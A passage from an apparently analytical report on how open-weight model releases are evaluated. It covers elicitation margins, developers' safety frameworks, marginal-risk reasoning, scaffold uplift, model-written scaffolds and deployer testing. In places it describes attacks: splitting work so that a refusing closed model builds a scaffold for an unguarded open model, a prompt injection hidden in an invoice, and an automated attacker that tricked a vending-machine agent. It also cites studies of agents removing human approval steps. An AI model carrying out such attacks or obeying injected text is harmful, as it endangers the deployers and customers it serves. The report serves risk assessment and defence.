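Thinking Machines also suggests hosted fine-tuning as a stage between selling access and publishing weights. Customers train the model on their own data and build their own scaffolds around it, but the weights stay on the company's servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. Like other kinds of staged release, this would show the company some of the scaffolds outsiders build, though attackers have good reason to save their best ideas until the weights are public. The company has not yet decided what evidence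 should be required to move a model from one stage to the next.

### The margin as a rule

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the developer puts into assessing them, which is a good reason not to take such results at face value. A developer can allow for this by adding an elicitation margin to the measured score and going ahead only if the total is below the danger threshold.

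Suppose a model scores 40 on a hacking test and the threshold is 60. If the developer adds an allowance of 15 points, the total is 55 and it can publish the model. With an allowance of 28, the same model totals 68, and the developer has to either hold it back, add protections that survive release, or show through better testing that a smaller allowance is enough.

In Starace's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's spread across scaffolds was 14 or 28 points, depending on how one counts the spoiled runs. Someone who wanted to publish could cite 14 points to justify a smaller margin, and someone who did not could cite 28 to justify a larger one, although neither figure measures hacking.

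The allowance also has to cover sampling error. If the score of 40 comes from 100 independent tasks, its standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or about five points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 50. A developer that wanted to cover bad luck in the choice of tasks would need ten of its 15 points for that, leaving five for better scaffolds.

A fixed margin in points also doesn't account for the model's starting score. Suppose instead that a better scaffold removes a fraction r of the model's failures. The score then rises from S to S + r(100 − S), and it reaches the threshold T when r = (T − S) / (100 − S). For a score of 40 and a threshold of 60, r is 20/60, or one third. Poetiq's scaffold removed one third of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A 15-point margin would not have covered an improvement of that size, though scaffolds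 may help less on many dangerous tasks because the answers are harder to check.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin, but the companies' own rules, as of summer 2026, leave the margin mostly to judgement.

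Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger threshold, and reserved 1% of computation for elicitation. The company dropped both figures in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a developer should require. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, a model needed only to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds to keep its existing protections.

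The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets no fixed margin. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with its evidence and reasoning, and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but its rules don't specify how large the underestimate might be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the lower-bound passage from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May. When the company explained the release of gpt-oss, it compared the scores with thresholds and experts but didn't specify a minimum margin.

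Google DeepMind comes closest to defining its margin as a length of time. It sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level, low enough to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Its evaluators try to match the scaffolds and computation that people will probably use with the model. If rapid progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

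The company may also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This could sensibly correct a badly placed threshold or explain away the alert, and outsiders have little means of telling which. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April 2026 version an improvement but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

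A margin in time suits a closed model because the company can restrict access if the next assessment finds a danger. For published weights, the margin would have to cover every scaffold that people write during the model's useful life. That period will end when attackers move on to stronger open models, but it is likely to be longer than the interval between assessments. For open releases, Google DeepMind also allows a different test, based on whether the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

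Meta uses a numeric threshold to decide which tests it must run. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk in the main hacking scenarios as "moderate or lower" and can skip the harder tests. If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high-risk until the harder tests are complete.

Allowing ten attempts adds some margin, but its size depends on the model. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 13% of single attempts would solve 75% of the challenges within ten attempts. But if the model always solved the same 75% and never solved the others, the extra attempts would not raise its score.

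Meta intends to get the rest of its margin from thorough elicitation, which is meant to find the upper limit of what the model can do. This is the most demanding of the four approaches for an open release, but it covers tools and scaffolds "in the current ecosystem", not those that people write later. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after a minor change to its scaffold, and it plans a new report for a release whose changes materially increase dangerous capabilities. Someone has to test the new scaffold to find out which kind of change it is.

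### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on comparing their models with ones that people could already download. This comparison estimates marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. This argument is sound for a single release if the comparison is fair.

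Comparing a new model with the best existing open model can fail when developers do it one after another. Suppose the danger threshold is 60, the best open model scores 40, and developers regard a lead of four points as insignificant. The first developer publishes a model that scores 44. The second compares its model with that one and publishes at 48. The fifth release reaches 60, though each developer can truthfully say that it added little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend that releasers also consider absolute risk.

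The baseline rose even while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model available for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This supported its conclusion that the release would not significantly advance the state of the art. The two other companies' releases had lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, though the model was as dangerous as before.

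Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach used a "moving target" and had no external oversight. The first criticism is right. The second is only partly right, because outside experts reviewed the method and changed parts of it, though they had no power to stop the release.

A comparison between models also depends on the scaffolds in which they ran. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, but it did not fine-tune the rival models and ran most of them without a browser. The rivals could probably have scored higher, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. A developer that elicited its own model badly would understate what its release adds. For example, the new model might score 40 in the developer's scaffold and the best public model 42, so publishing would seem to add nothing.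 In a scaffold that someone writes a month later, the new model might score 62 and the public model 45. Such reversals are plausible, since *SciWorkBench* found that different models do best in different scaffolds.

Comparing an open model with closed ones can also understate the risk of releasing it. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. But OpenAI can police access to o3, so an open model that only matches a closed one still gives attackers something new.

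The best reply is that no developer can keep the baseline low alone. Anthropic makes this argument about advanced AI in general, saying that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The history of gpt-oss gives the argument some support. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, so withholding gpt-oss would have delayed attackers' access to such a model only slightly.

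This argument is persuasive when several developers have similarly capable models and the rival models are already public. It is much weaker for a developer whose model is ahead of every other open model, because its release will become the baseline for the next release. It is also weaker when the rival model is only expected, since each company can then justify publishing by pointing to what the others are about to release.

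Releasers can stop the baseline from rising by fixing it at a date. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is based on what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta counts a catastrophic outcome as new if people could not bring it about with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Under either rule, a series of releases eventually crosses the threshold, however little each one adds.

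The companies can still consider marginal risk after a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind may accept a model partly because similar ones are publicly available with few protections. Anthropic may also rely on such a comparison, but if it is a major factor in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which must explain how competitors' models compare. This requires a company to record that it is taking a step in the five-step climb from 40 to 60, but doesn't prevent the climb.

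### Releasers that report little, and one that removed the material

Most of this detail comes from a few companies. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for one leading model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and scaffolds, although for some methods OpenAI did not specify which evaluations used them. The institute marked Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as "Not Mentioned".

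A company may do work that it doesn't report, but the developers of all three open-weight models in the comparison (Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6) reported none. The three developers that described their methods did so for closed models, which they could still have withdrawn. The results for open-weight models would have looked somewhat better if the institute had chosen gpt-oss to represent OpenAI, and Meta has since adopted the much stricter rules described above. When a developer reports nothing, the first public evidence may have to come from outsiders who test the model after release, as some have done with Z.ai's later GLM-5.2.

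To limit misuse, Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. It reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model, so most of the gain evidently came from other training. If the remaining failures were independent across attempts, a scaffold that allowed a single retry would raise the score from 81% to 96%, above the score before the removal. Retries would help much less if the model fails because it lacks particular knowledge, which is the kind of failure the removal was meant to cause. The overall score does not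 show which kind of failure is more common.

Other evidence on removing training data is mixed. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did roughly as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such cut. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, from this and more successful attempts, that the method can work but may be sensitive to how developers do it. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to have a more lasting effect than filtering out a narrow topic.

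Hacking skills may be especially hard to filter out of training data. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings in particular documents, so a developer might withhold those without much effect on ordinary use. An attacker's skills overlap heavily with those of a good programmer or security engineer, which are among the main reasons people want the model. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the harmful skills from the useful ones.

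Removing material has an advantage over adding a margin because it can make the model worse at hacking in many scaffolds without the developer having to guess which ones people will build. The developer still has to decide when the model is safe enough. Moonshot published its model with a score of 81%, which would have triggered Meta's harder tests if it had come from Meta's simple challenges.

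## Whether scaffold uplift can be bounded in advance

Scaffold uplift is the gain in capability from changing a model's scaffold while its weights stay the same. An elicitation margin is only as good as the developer's estimate of the uplift from other people's scaffolds. A developer who could bound that uplift before release would know how much margin to leave.

The strongest ceiling would be a worst-case bound, such as a guarantee that no possible scaffold will take these weights above a score of 60 on a hacking test. Testing cannot establish this because nobody can test every possible program, so the guarantee would need a proof or a physical reason. It also cannot hold for literally every scaffold, since a scaffold can be any program, including one that ignores the model and passes the task to a stronger one. The bound makes sense only if it excludes scaffolds that contain other models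 or ready-made solutions, and attackers have no reason to avoid those scaffolds.

A statistical forecast is weaker than a guaranteed bound. An example is a 90% chance that the best scaffold published by next December will score below 60. Such a forecast requires a record of how much past scaffolds raised scores, a reason to expect future scaffolds to follow the same pattern, and enough earlier forecasts to check that events given a 90% chance happened about nine times in ten.

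A developer can also limit the claim to a given attacker budget and period. It might say that a team with $1 million and six months will not get the model above 60 before the end of 2027. The evidence for this is a serious attempt by people with at least those resources, plus an allowance for better methods that appear during the period. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss came close to this, though its scaffolds were basic. Experiments can support this kind of bound much more directly than the others, but it applies only until the stated date.

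### Testing several scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator tests n scaffolds and outsiders later write m more. If the scaffolds are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they appear is unrelated to how good they are, and there are no ties, then each of the n + m scaffolds is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the best future scaffold beats the best tested one is therefore m/(n + m). If the evaluator tests five and outsiders write 45, the probability is 45/50, or 90%. To bring it down to 10%, the evaluator would have to test 405.

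This result holds for any distribution of scores, so it can't be used to estimate how much better the winner will be. If scores followed a normal curve, the best of five would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 50 would average 2.25. With a standard deviation of eight points, the 45 extra scaffolds would raise the best score by about nine points on average. Five results are too few to show whether the distribution is normal or has a long tail of rare, excellent scaffolds.

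The 90% is also optimistic, because people who write scaffolds copy what worked before. Suppose each future scaffold is as good as the best of three from today's pool. The 45 future scaffolds then count as 135 draws, and the probability that at least one beats all five tested scaffolds rises to 135/140, or 96%. An evaluator who tests today's five best scaffolds instead of five typical ones starts with an advantage, but loses it as better ones appear.

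Tests in several scaffolds may be more useful for ranking models than for predicting their absolute scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the models' ranking stayed stable. A stable ranking helps a developer judge whether its model is more capable than those already public, but it is much less help in judging whether the model will stay below a fixed danger threshold.

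### Converting gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains on a common scale. It estimated the compute-equivalent gain from tools, prompts, scaffolds and other improvements made after a model's initial training. This gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that scores as well without the improvement as the original does with it.

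If scaffolds could never improve a model's performance more than a tenfold increase in training computation would, an evaluator could test a model trained with ten times the computation and treat its score as a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the improvements they surveyed raised performance more than a fivefold increase would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

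"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" could estimate a gain for only one agent scaffold, LATS, which searches over several lines of action and reflects on failures. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. The paper estimates that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation would have. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as generating a single answer.

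On questions that require combining facts from several documents, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points, while moving from ReAct to the same scaffold, LATS, added 39. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or roughly 400. Davidson and colleagues warned that this estimate rested on only two data points. A measure that varies this much between tests of one scaffold can't be used to set an upper limit for scaffolds in general.

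For many agent tasks, C′ does not exist, because a bare model cannot run code or browse the web however much computation goes into its training. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead. They suspected that combining many improvements brings diminishing returns, but lacked the data to test this and left open whether the total has a ceiling. In the meantime, they recommended treating any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound and leaving a safety buffer.

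In reassessing what scaffolds contribute, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that agent scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023. Most later evidence is reported in benchmark points, which are harder to compare across tests. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that a major upgrade in February 2026 significantly improved models' scores on that set of software faults. It changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unclear.

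### Forecasts and how they fared

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted in February 2025 how well agents would do in January 2026. They fitted a straight line from the release dates of leading models to their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those ratings to scores on agent tests. For a conservative forecast, they used 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. For a second forecast, they added the best published results from any scaffold.

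The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in the 100-line scaffold and 77.6% in the elaborate one that Guo and colleagues listed. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives GPT-5.1's score as 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold and 76.3% in OpenAI's own report. The 54% forecast was therefore 14 to 23 points too low, and the highest of these scores was about nine points below the 87% forecast.

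The forecasts were least accurate about scaffold uplift. They implied that the best scaffold would score 33 points higher than a simple one, but the difference was less than one point for Opus 4.5 and about eight for GPT-5.1. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of what scaffolds used to make them do, such as reasoning at length and checking their work. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models and might be too conservative. Some models may also have seen the answers in training, a risk that Epoch AI rates as high for this test.

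Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not tell developers how the weights they release will perform in new scaffolds, because it predicts only what new models will do by a certain date. The closest evidence in the study is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, though the two results may come from different versions of the model.

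The forecasts were also very uncertain. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on past data, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 points. That test covered periods as short as two months and used question-answering tests rather than agent tasks. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, their 95% interval for when agents would match experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A developer that based its safety margin on an interval that wide could publish almost nothing.

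A forecast score may also be a poor guide to what the agent can do outside the test. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so a scaffold that allowed this might get more solutions accepted. Test scores may not overstate hacking ability in this way, since an exploit has to work but doesn't need a maintainer's approval.

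### Scaffolds written by models

An evaluator can have a model search for better scaffolds instead of trying to predict what people will build. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models improve their own scaffolds. Each model starts in a minimal scaffold and attempts a set of tasks. The system groups the failures by cause, and the model proposes several small changes to the scaffold, each aimed at one recurring failure. The system then reruns the tasks and keeps a change only if it improves results on at least one of two task sets without lowering them on the other. The model sees failures from only one of these sets.

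The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed on each set before and after this process. AppWorld tests agents on tasks that involve several everyday apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

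Many of the changes were only a sentence or two of instructions. For example, the changes to MiniMax's scaffold included an instruction to create the required output file early and a rule that interrupts the model after 50 tool messages.

GLM-5's new scaffold removed 73% of the model's failures on AppWorld but only 7% on SWE-bench Verified. A developer that used the uplift measured on software repair to set a margin for work across several apps would have set it far too low, even with the same model and search method.

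These gains come partly from the weak starting scaffold, and a competent engineer might have made many of the same changes. The results on the hidden tasks are also somewhat inflated because the system used those tasks to decide which changes to keep. Some task sets were small, so GLM-5's improvement on the hidden software tasks, from 48.5% to 50.0%, amounts to one more pass in 66 attempts. The search still lets an evaluator find easily fixed failures with little effort before an outsider does.

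In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model, the builder, write a scaffold for a weaker model. The builder had a coding environment, access to the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers about what people in a story believe or want. It could write any scaffold, test it and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions of the same kind that the builder had not seen.

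GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 without a scaffold, 0.681 in scaffolds it wrote for itself, and 0.875 in scaffolds the stronger GPT-5.5 wrote for it. The best single run reached 0.912. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, the average rose from 0.711 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.856 at its highest. The number of times a model tested the scaffold it was writing made little difference, so a weak model could not make up for poor ideas with more trials.

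Much of this improvement came from ordinary code rather than the weights. The builders often found regularities in the questions and wrote code that answered them without calling the model. Scaffolds that answered more questions this way tended to score higher. In one run by Opus 4.7, code or fixed rules answered essentially every question, so the score of 0.879 reflects the scaffold rather than GPT-5.4-mini. A safety evaluator can check for this by putting a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the score barely falls, withholding the stronger weights would not prevent the harm.

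The study also covers only one kind of reasoning, and many of its questions have a structure that is easier to exploit with code than an unfamiliar computer network would be. Gains were smaller where there was less room for improvement. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 0.761 and rose to an average of 0.871 across five builders, but in nine of the 20 pairings of a builder with a question set, the builder's scaffolds lowered the model's average.

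For open weights, the important result is that a better scaffold builder got more from the same model. A published model may therefore be able to do more each time someone releases a model that writes better scaffolds, even though the published weights stay the same. A test run in 2026 with the best available builder could be out of date in 2027, when hobbyists have a better one. The developer would have no new version of its own model to prompt another evaluation.

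An attacker might also divide the work between two models. A closed model may refuse to attack a network but still write software that keeps notes, retries failed commands and checks results, because that request looks like ordinary engineering. The attacker could then use that scaffold to run an open-weight model without safeguards, which would carry out the attack. How much this would add to a real attack is uncertain, because the builders in the study could see sample tasks with answers and an attacker may not have an equivalent.

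There are reasons to expect the rise to slow. Opus 4.7 gained most from the first increase in reasoning effort and less from later ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, a scaffold people designed for such questions scored 0.939, higher than the scaffolds from any of the automatic builders, so skilled human work would still have given the better estimate of what was reachable. A model good enough to write much better scaffolds may also soon have an open-weight successor that attackers prefer to the old weights.

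### Worst-case fine-tuning as a stand-in

A developer might hope to avoid guessing how much scaffolds will help by fine-tuning the model heavily on the dangerous task. If fine-tuning can give the model every ability a scaffold would have added, the fine-tuned model's score is an upper limit on what the original model could do in future scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on a similar expectation when they tested gpt-oss.

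Training seems to replace some of the benefit of tools. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trained a model that reads images to use visual tools. The accuracy it gained from using them peaked at 6.4 percentage points, then fell to 3.6 while overall accuracy was still rising, probably because the model was learning to do without the tools. But the study distinguishes questions where the tool recovers detail that the model's own image processing has discarded. Training the model to reason better can't restore that detail, just as fine-tuning on old documents can't replace a search for today's news.

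Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, found a more basic limit. They recorded a model working in a scaffold and trained a second model of the same size to reproduce the whole process alone. Their theoretical example is a search for a route through a network of one-way links.

The scaffold uses the model only to determine whether there is a direct service from one station to another. It keeps a list of stations reachable from the departure station. It starts with the departure station, queries the model to find which others have a direct service from there, adds them to the list and repeats the process from each new station. When it finds no new stations, it checks whether the destination is on the list. With N stations, this takes at most N² easy queries.

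The student has to read the whole map and say whether a route exists. The student's layers perform a fixed number of rounds of computation, however large the map is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Deciding whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, whose problems need very little memory if the solver can guess each step correctly. Gai and colleagues assume, as most theorists believe, that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If so, no student of this kind can answer correctly for every map, however it is trained.

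Letting the student write a few reasoning steps does not help. Suppose the input has length n and the student writes c·log₂(n + 1) symbols from an alphabet of size s. There are then s^(c·log₂(n + 1)) = (n + 1)^(c·log₂ s) possible texts. For fixed c and s, this number is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-size circuit can check every text in parallel and remain in TC⁰. The argument fails if the length of the reasoning grows much faster than log n.

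Gai and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. Tiny student models trained on bracket sequences and box-pushing puzzles could not match same-sized models in search scaffolds, even with more examples or longer training. Larger students did better and in some cases overtook the scaffolded model. Students of the original size could match a model in a simple scaffold that only deleted the last few symbols after an error, at least on sequences like those they were trained on.

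In a test on competition mathematics, the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% in a scaffold that made 85 calls and merged the answers in stages. A student model of the same size, trained on the scaffold's successful runs, levelled off near 36%, about two fifths of the gain. Training more of its weights barely helped, but a student with four billion parameters closed the gap.

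The theorem itself does little to weaken the proxy for current models. It covers students whose reasoning is very short relative to the problem, while current reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. In another experiment, on arithmetic, a student with a long enough chain of reasoning matched the scaffold. The theorem also concerns every possible input as problems grow without limit, so it gives no number for a hacking test of a particular size. OpenAI's fine-tuned model also had a terminal, where a capable model could write the route-finding program itself.

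The Qwen result is harder to dismiss because it involves a real model, though a small one. The researchers had switched off its extended reasoning and trained it by imitation. A developer with a large budget could probably recover more of the scaffold's gain by rewarding the model for correct answers and letting it reason for longer. But the experiment refutes the assumption that further training of the same weights always improves performance at least as much as a scaffold does.

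Testing a fine-tuned model in a basic scaffold gives only a lower bound on what a user can achieve, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them and then put the result in a better scaffold. Worst-case fine-tuning is still worth doing because it can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but the developer should also run the fine-tuned model in the best scaffolds it can find or have another model write. The developer can also run the same tests on a larger model from the same family. If the larger model remains well below the danger threshold, the smaller one probably has a safety margin. This comparison isn't possible for the largest model in a family.

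### Where partial bounds hold

A developer may be able to bound the uplift for a particular danger. If the model fails a step, apparently because it lacks a fact, an evaluator can give it every relevant public document and test it again. If the model then succeeds, an attacker may need only a better search tool. If it still fails, retrieval alone won't be enough, though a scaffold that helps the model use the documents might be. This bound is most convincing when the missing knowledge is unpublished, and it holds only until someone publishes it.

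If a model's results stop improving in one scaffold, that is only weak evidence that they would not improve in another. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, to 32 million, barely changed a preliminary estimate of its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. This suggests that a shortage of tokens was not limiting the model in that scaffold, but a different scaffold might use the extra tokens better. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found no statistically significant differences between prompts and settings for gpt-oss on 198 hard science questions, where its scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The same article says that scaffolds still have an outsized effect on agent tasks.

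A plateau can also end when the scaffold makes more calls. Gai and colleagues tried their mathematics scaffold on QED-Nano, a small proof-writing model. Versions that made five to seven calls did not clearly beat a single attempt, but one that made 40 calls did. An evaluator who had stopped at seven calls would have concluded that scaffolding did not help.

Some tasks remain difficult with every scaffold tried so far. In Qian and colleagues' study, even the eight strongest scaffolds answered only 70% of the questions with the most deeply nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. Laboratory work imposes a firmer limit, because someone still has to run the experiments. A developer can rely on a limit like these only if the attack needs the step it applies to and the attacker has no easier way around that step.

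Cost limits some attackers much more than others. If a simple attempt costs $2 and a scaffold uses 80 times as much computation, as LATS did, each scaffolded attempt costs $160. A budget of $100,000 then buys 625 attempts instead of 50,000. That cost would stop most hobbyists but not a well-funded group, and the limit weakens as computation gets cheaper.

A bound built from this evidence should state the budget, the tasks, the best builder model the evaluators used and the date the bound expires. It should expire early if a markedly better builder appears or if someone publishes the knowledge the model lacked. Nobody can recall open weights when a bound expires, so the period has to cover the model's useful life.

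## What scaffold builders and deployers can test

The letting agency can check which tools its agent is connected to, while the developer that released the model's weights has to guess. The agency also knows that the agent reads email from anyone who has its address and can see tenants' bank details, and that one busy member of staff approves the payments above £200 on Friday afternoons. The developer doesn't know these details, which largely determine how much harm a mistake could do.

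The scaffold builder knows the system prompt, the retry rules and the default permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in HubSpot's product for building business agents, the platform can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the underlying model. A good test of the finished system therefore needs information from both the platform and the business.

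### A test the letting agency could run

The agency would start by listing every tool the agent can use, what each one can read or change, and who can supply text that the model will read. The list should include add-ons. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports that Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public "skills", which are packages that extend an agent. The agency should also work out how much the agent could do without approval. For example, with a limit of £200 per payment, an agent could spend £10,000 a day by making 50 payments.

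Next, the agency needs test cases from its own work, such as a hundred past jobs with known correct outcomes. It can run these on copies of its records with dummy bank accounts. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning a company's requirements into automatic tests and presents 94 tasks built this way with seven companies. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in the Claude Code scaffold and 53 in the Codex scaffold, so the agency shouldn't rely on a score from someone else's scaffold.

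The agency can then run each job twice, once with the model in a plain loop and once in the full product. The tools should be the same both times, or the agency won't know whether the tools or the rest of the scaffold caused any difference.

This comparison has to measure useful work as well as harm. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of office requests that began with harmless edits and led to a risky one, such as removing a human approval step. It then checked the files themselves rather than relying on the agents' reports. The open-weight GLM 5.1 made the unsafe change in 21% to 23% of cases in all three scaffolds tested. GPT-5.3 Codex made it in 23.1% of cases in the paper's plain scaffold and only 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, where it also rarely made the harmless edits.

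Bisconti and colleagues therefore also calculate a score of B × (C − U), or zero if U is larger than C. B is the share of harmless tasks the agent completes correctly, C is how often it changes the file when the request is harmless, and U is how often it makes the unsafe change when the request is risky. An agent that does nothing and an agent that does everything it is told both score zero. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 68.5% in the plain scaffold and 0.6% in the Codex scaffold. Each agent ran each scenario only once, so small differences between scaffolds mean little.

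For misuse tests, the agency's staff can pose as people with a reason to cheat. A fake contractor, for example, might send an invoice with hidden instructions to the agent (prompt injection). Failure tests cover problems that nobody causes on purpose, such as two tenants with the same name or a calendar that returns errors. OpenAI ran a misuse test on an AI-run vending machine in its office. An automated attacker practised on a simulated copy, then got the real machine to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A releaser's general tests would probably miss these weaknesses, because they depend on the shop's own tools.

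An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. If it makes no forbidden payment in n independent cases, the highest failure rate q consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q is roughly 3/n. Passing a hundred cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, or 60 forbidden payments a month if the agent handles 2,000 emails in that time. The agency should keep its approval step even if the agent passes.

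A deployer also needs to test again after a change. For *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw, a free scaffold for personal agents, and five commercial products based on it. In OpenClaw, 40 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In KimiClaw, Moonshot's hosted product, 84 succeeded with the same Kimi K2.5. Of the 12 attacks that spread between machines, 8 succeeded in KimiClaw and 1 in OpenClaw. But KimiClaw stopped all 15 attempts to steal data, three of which had worked in OpenClaw. These groups are small, but a deployer who switched between these products could not assume that the old results still held.

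After a change of model or scaffold, the agency should rerun every test case. After adding a tool, it could rerun the cases that involve the tool and a sample of the rest. Open weights make this easier because a downloaded model stays the same until the agency replaces the file, while the supplier of a closed model may change or retire it.

### The banking-conduct experiment

Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, ran a careful comparison of this kind in *The Harness Is the Model*, published in November 2026. He chose four open-weight models that a bank could run on its own premises and tested each as a customer-service agent in a simulated bank. The agent had 13 tools for making changes, such as refunding a fee, and six for looking up information. A 40-section manual set the rules, many of them based on EU law.

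Each model ran in five scaffolds:

- **Pipeline:** ordinary software gathers the facts, and the model returns its decision in one structured reply.
- **Tool loop:** the model looks things up step by step with the whole manual in view.
- **Policy search:** the same loop, but the model has to search for the relevant part of the manual.
- **Long history:** the tool loop with 80 harmless entries about the customer added.
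- **Reviewer:** the tool loop with a second call to the same model, which can block an action or message.

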